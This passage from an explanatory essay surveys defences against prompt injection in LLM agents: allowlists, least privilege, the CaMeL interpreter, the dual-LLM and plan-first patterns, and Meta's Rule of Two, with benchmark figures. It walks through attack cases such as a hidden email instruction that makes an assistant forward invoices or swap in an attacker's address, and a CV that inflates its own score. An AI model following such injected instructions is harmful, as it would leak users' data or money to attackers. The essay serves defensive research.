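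A rule helps only if it covers the harm, as the 53% miss rate on cloud systems shows. An allowlist of recipients is harder to get around than a list of known dangers, because an attacker who fools every judge must still find a way to benefit from a message to someone on the list.

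## Can a system be built so that a missed attack does little harm?

An email assistant that cannot send messages cannot forward anyone's invoices, even if an attacker misleads it completely. This is an example of prevention by design, which means building a system so that an attack cannot cause the harm even if nothing detects it. The defender does not need a sample of the attack, so the argument against signatures does not apply here.

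Operators need to plan for successful attacks because persistent attackers often get through. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. When the model worked as a programming agent, adaptive prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each try had had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred tries would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some cases were probably much harder to attack than others.

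### Refusing whatever nobody has permitted

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argue that a system should refuse access unless somebody has granted it, a principle they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Their main reason is that mistakes are then easier to notice. For example, if a developer leaves a supplier off an AI assistant's allowlist, the assistant refuses to write to that supplier and somebody soon complains, whereas if a criminal's address is missing from a denylist, the message goes out and perhaps nobody notices.

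Another principle, least privilege, is to give each program only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong.

Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, argued more bluntly against denylists. A typical antivirus product of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. Listing those 30 and blocking everything else would take far less work and also stop viruses that nobody had seen. Ranum called the usual approach "enumerating badness" and considered the need for regular signature updates a clear symptom of it. On one online banking project, the client wanted to divert known attacks away from its website. Ranum persuaded the client to instead divert every request that did not match a complete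 list of correctly formed web addresses.

Ranum expected managers to object that nobody could list everything a large organisation runs, and replied that a chief technology officer ought to know. That is fair for the programs on a company's computers, though somebody has to update the list whenever staff need a new program. It doesn't work for a chatbot, because nobody can list the acceptable answers to every question. An agent is somewhere in between, because its answers are open-ended but it may have only a dozen tools and a few hundred regular correspondents.

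### Two kinds of flaw that developers designed out

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Many websites built these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so an attacker could type text that the database would run as part of the command. This problem, known as SQL injection, was solved by the parameterised query rather than by better recognition of malicious text, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. In a parameterised query, the developer writes a command with a blank for the visitor's text. The database fixes the structure of the command before the blank is filled, then treats whatever goes into it as a value.

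According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites. Better defaults and methods made it rare, but only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

Memory flaws, such as the one behind the Slammer worm, have a similar history. They let an attacker's data spill into memory that controls what the program does next. Filters can block some of these attacks, but the lasting remedies change the program or the machine. Programs can check that data fits the space set aside for it, and computers can refuse to run anything stored as data. David C also describes a feature of ARM processors that labels memory by its purpose and enforces the labels. On Android, Google's phone operating system, memory flaws fell as a share of all security flaws when developers moved new code to languages that enforce these limits automatically.

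Narisetty and colleagues conclude from this history that "detection lost and structure won". They work for LaunchSafe, which builds tools on this principle, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But David C, who writes for a government agency, tells the history of SQL injection in much the same way.

### Why prompt injection may not have the same cure

David C nevertheless thinks it is dangerous to treat prompt injection as another form of SQL injection. A database handles commands and values differently, so a developer can keep them apart. A language model has no equivalent of the blank in a parameterised query. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, or mark some of the text as data. These methods make attacks harder, but the model still has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore believes that prompt injection may never be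 fully fixed in the way that SQL injection can be.

David C thinks a better comparison is with a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

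This is a judgement about current models, not a proof, and it concerns what happens inside the model. A developer can still separate commands from data in the ordinary software around the model. David C recommends this and passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it is processing that person's text. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's message should not be able to either.

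### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text out of the plan

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the university ETH Zurich, published the best-known system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models with different privileges. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL works:

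1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and calls the tools that the program names.
3. If a step requires somebody to understand untrusted text, the program gives that text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools, and the privileged model never sees its answer. The program can require the answer to have a particular form, such as an email address.
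4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the rules for that tool. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

For the email assistant's summary of the overnight mail, the program might be:

```
messages = read_mail(since="last night")
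summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", messages)
show_user(summary)
```

The stranger's message may trick the quarantined model into trying to forward the invoices, but that model can only write text. The program has no step that sends anything, and nothing in the mail can add one.

The records in step 4 matter when the task does involve sending. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the latest invoice to a new accountant, whose address is in this morning's mail. The program now has a sending step, and the quarantined model has to find the address. A hidden instruction could make the model return the attacker's address instead. Willison's original design would have sent the invoice there, a flaw he learned of from the CaMeL paper. CaMeL's interpreter has a record that the address came from an email. If the address is not on a list of trusted recipients, the interpreter can prompt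 the user to approve the message.

A plain allowlist would require the same approval, even if the user had typed the accountant's address into the request. In that case, CaMeL could treat the address as trusted and send the invoice without asking. The records also let the interpreter protect particular files. For example, if only the finance team may read a document, the interpreter can refuse to send it to anyone else, including people the user writes to every day.

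Willison particularly likes that CaMeL does not rely on another AI model to recognise attacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) that the system seemed to be "an important advance".

The protection depends on the interpreter keeping its records correctly, which is easy to get wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tackles this with a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. Its main theorem, a form of "noninterference", says roughly that untrusted values cannot influence trusted ones, though it ignores anything an attacker might learn from whether a program finishes. A computer has checked the proofs, and they apply to the interpreter that runs the agent, so every agent written in the language has the same guarantee.

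### How much usefulness does CaMeL cost?

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and stopped every injection of the kind it was designed to stop. It used almost three times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

However, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, as Li, Wen and colleagues point out in *AgentDyn* (2026). They wrote 60 harder tasks, such as shopping and managing software projects, that all require this. In these tasks, the agent also reads helpful instructions, such as a note on a checkout page to log in first. The table gives their results for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

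| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o. It fixes its program before reading anything, so it could not follow even the helpful instructions it read later. Progent controls access to each tool with rules that can change during a task, and DRIFT starts with a plan but can approve changes to it. Both completed some tasks and did better with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 25% with Progent and 37% with DRIFT.

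AgentDyn probably understates performance in everyday use, because every task in it needs a change of plan, while most real assistants will have a mixture of tasks. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, although asking is the obvious way to get an unplanned step approved. If CaMeL completed 82% of the tasks it could plan in advance and none of the others, which would roughly fit its AgentDojo result, it would complete about 57% of a workload in which 30% of tasks needed a new plan.

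An agent that operates a computer through its screen is a harder case, since it normally looks at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model plan for everything the screen might show. The resulting programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. This version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance with five tries at each task, but only 28% with a single try. The higher figure assumes that someone can tell which try worked.

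An attacker could not add a step to these programs but could sometimes influence which branch the agent took, for example to send it to a malicious website. The extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably prevent this. CaMeL's rules about tools are also hard to apply when an agent works by clicking on a screen. A rule can limit who receives an email, but a click at a particular point might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what the screen shows there.

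### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL is not designed to stop injections that only change text. The stranger's message could still make the quarantined model leave the bank's warning out of the summary, and the program would run as planned. Narisetty and colleagues expect this gap to grow as people act on more text from agents.

Private information can also leak indirectly. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker could sometimes work out a private value from how the program behaved, even though it never sent the value to anyone. The system also treats the user's own request as trusted, so if someone tricks the user into pasting a stranger's text into the request, the system will label that text as trusted too.

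Some useful tasks also require the assistant to act on what a stranger wrote. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and, if it is a meeting request, adding it to the calendar. Systems usually handle this by asking the user, but even experts make mistakes when they are tired. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. Somebody must also write and update the rules for each tool, which makes Willison nervous even after two decades of work on application security.

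### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

A developer who does not need a general-purpose agent can get much of this protection with a simpler system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

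| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, if every listed action is safe |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads untrusted text | Change what the actions contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
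| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only by name, while a model without tools reads it | Change the text or an address taken from it |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before anyone reads the untrusted text | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action that the prompt requested |

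CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute", with the added records of where each value came from.

The map-reduce design suits the recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a separate model reads each CV and can return only a score, a hidden instruction could raise the score of the CV that contains it but could not change anyone else's or send the other applications to a stranger. The unsuitable candidate might still get an interview. In a similar example about invoices, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a malicious file could make the model count it as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same by submitting a real invoice.

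They believe an email assistant would lose little by planning first, because untrusted mail should rarely determine its actions. That seems right for summarising a project or telling colleagues about a holiday, but wrong for the tasks in AgentDyn, where an agent may have to fetch a login code from an email before it can finish a purchase. A company could offer an assistant for the first kind of task now with fairly strong protection. If it offers one for tasks like those in AgentDyn, it could ask the user to approve unplanned steps.

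Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quicker way to check a design. It lists three properties that an agent might have:

- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session unless a person supervises it or the developer has another reliable check. An email assistant that reads all mail, has access to the whole inbox and sends messages freely has all three. Meta suggests letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has approved a draft. Only the last option is practical here, because summarising the user's mail requires access to private data and most inboxes contain messages from strangers.

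This rule is cruder than CaMeL because it applies to a whole session rather than to each value, but a developer can use it without building an interpreter. Meta says the rule does not prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reviewing it.

### Tests and guidance from 2026

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a simple separation of this kind on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The test used 649 attacks chosen because they had succeeded against a single agent running on GPT-5 mini. Dividing the tools between separate agents reduced the success rate to 0.31%, or two attacks. Requiring structured messages between agents, without dividing the tools, reduced it less, to 14.18%, or 92 attacks. With both measures, no attack succeeded, but nobody had adapted the attacks to the new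 design.

Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for the agent and tested it on three AgentDojo applications. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack, which tried to influence the language model that writes and updates Progent's rules, succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

This is much better than the detectors did against Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded on 71% to 94% of tasks. But the tests are not equivalent, because Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten attack, while Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search that learned from its failures. The handwritten attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests that it may have been weak. In one of the three applications, no attack worked even without Progent. Leaving that application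 out raises the average success rates to about 39% without Progent, 6% with it, and 4% with it under the handwritten attack, so Progent still helped a great deal.

With the protection, task completion under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

Developers have begun to recommend limits on what agents may do, however good their detectors are. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) warns that a valid login does not show which actions an agent is authorised to take. It tells security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits.

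### Harms that only detection can reach

Limiting a system's permissions does little when the harm is the text itself. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the dangerous action is answering the user, which is what a chatbot is for. The developer cannot prevent this by removing a tool or blocking a recipient, and needs a model that refuses or a check that recognises the content, such as Anthropic's classifiers. CaMeL does not help because it trusts the user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak.

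Detection is also necessary because preventive designs have flaws of their own. Schneier has long argued that prevention eventually fails, so defenders must also detect attacks and respond to them. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the appeal of detection in 1975. An army that knows an enemy has seen its battle plan may be able to make a new one. They compared this approach to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, so that a thief can get in but will leave obvious damage. They thought it less suitable for computers, where an intruder may leave no damage and can alter the records.

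An operator can reduce that problem by keeping an agent's logs where the agent cannot change them. Whether a response comes in time depends on the kind of harm. If a bank holds payments for an hour and an alarm reaches a reviewer within ten minutes, the reviewer can cancel a fraudulent payment before it leaves the bank. Nobody can recall a leaked contract, so it is worth accepting more inconvenience to prevent the leak.

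| Harm | What prevention by design can do | What detection can do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends data or money to a stranger | Block the action without recognising the attack | Catch some attempts and help to reverse a payment |
| An agent makes a bad choice among permitted actions | Limit the choices available | Flag unusual choices for review |
| A summary is false or leaves something out | Very little | Compare the summary with the original messages, at extra cost |
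| A chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions | Very little, unless the developer restricts who can use it | Block the answer if a classifier recognises the content |

Strict permissions can also make detection easier. If an assistant has a fixed plan, an attempt to use a tool outside that plan is a strong sign that something is wrong. The system has already refused the action, so a reviewer has time to investigate.
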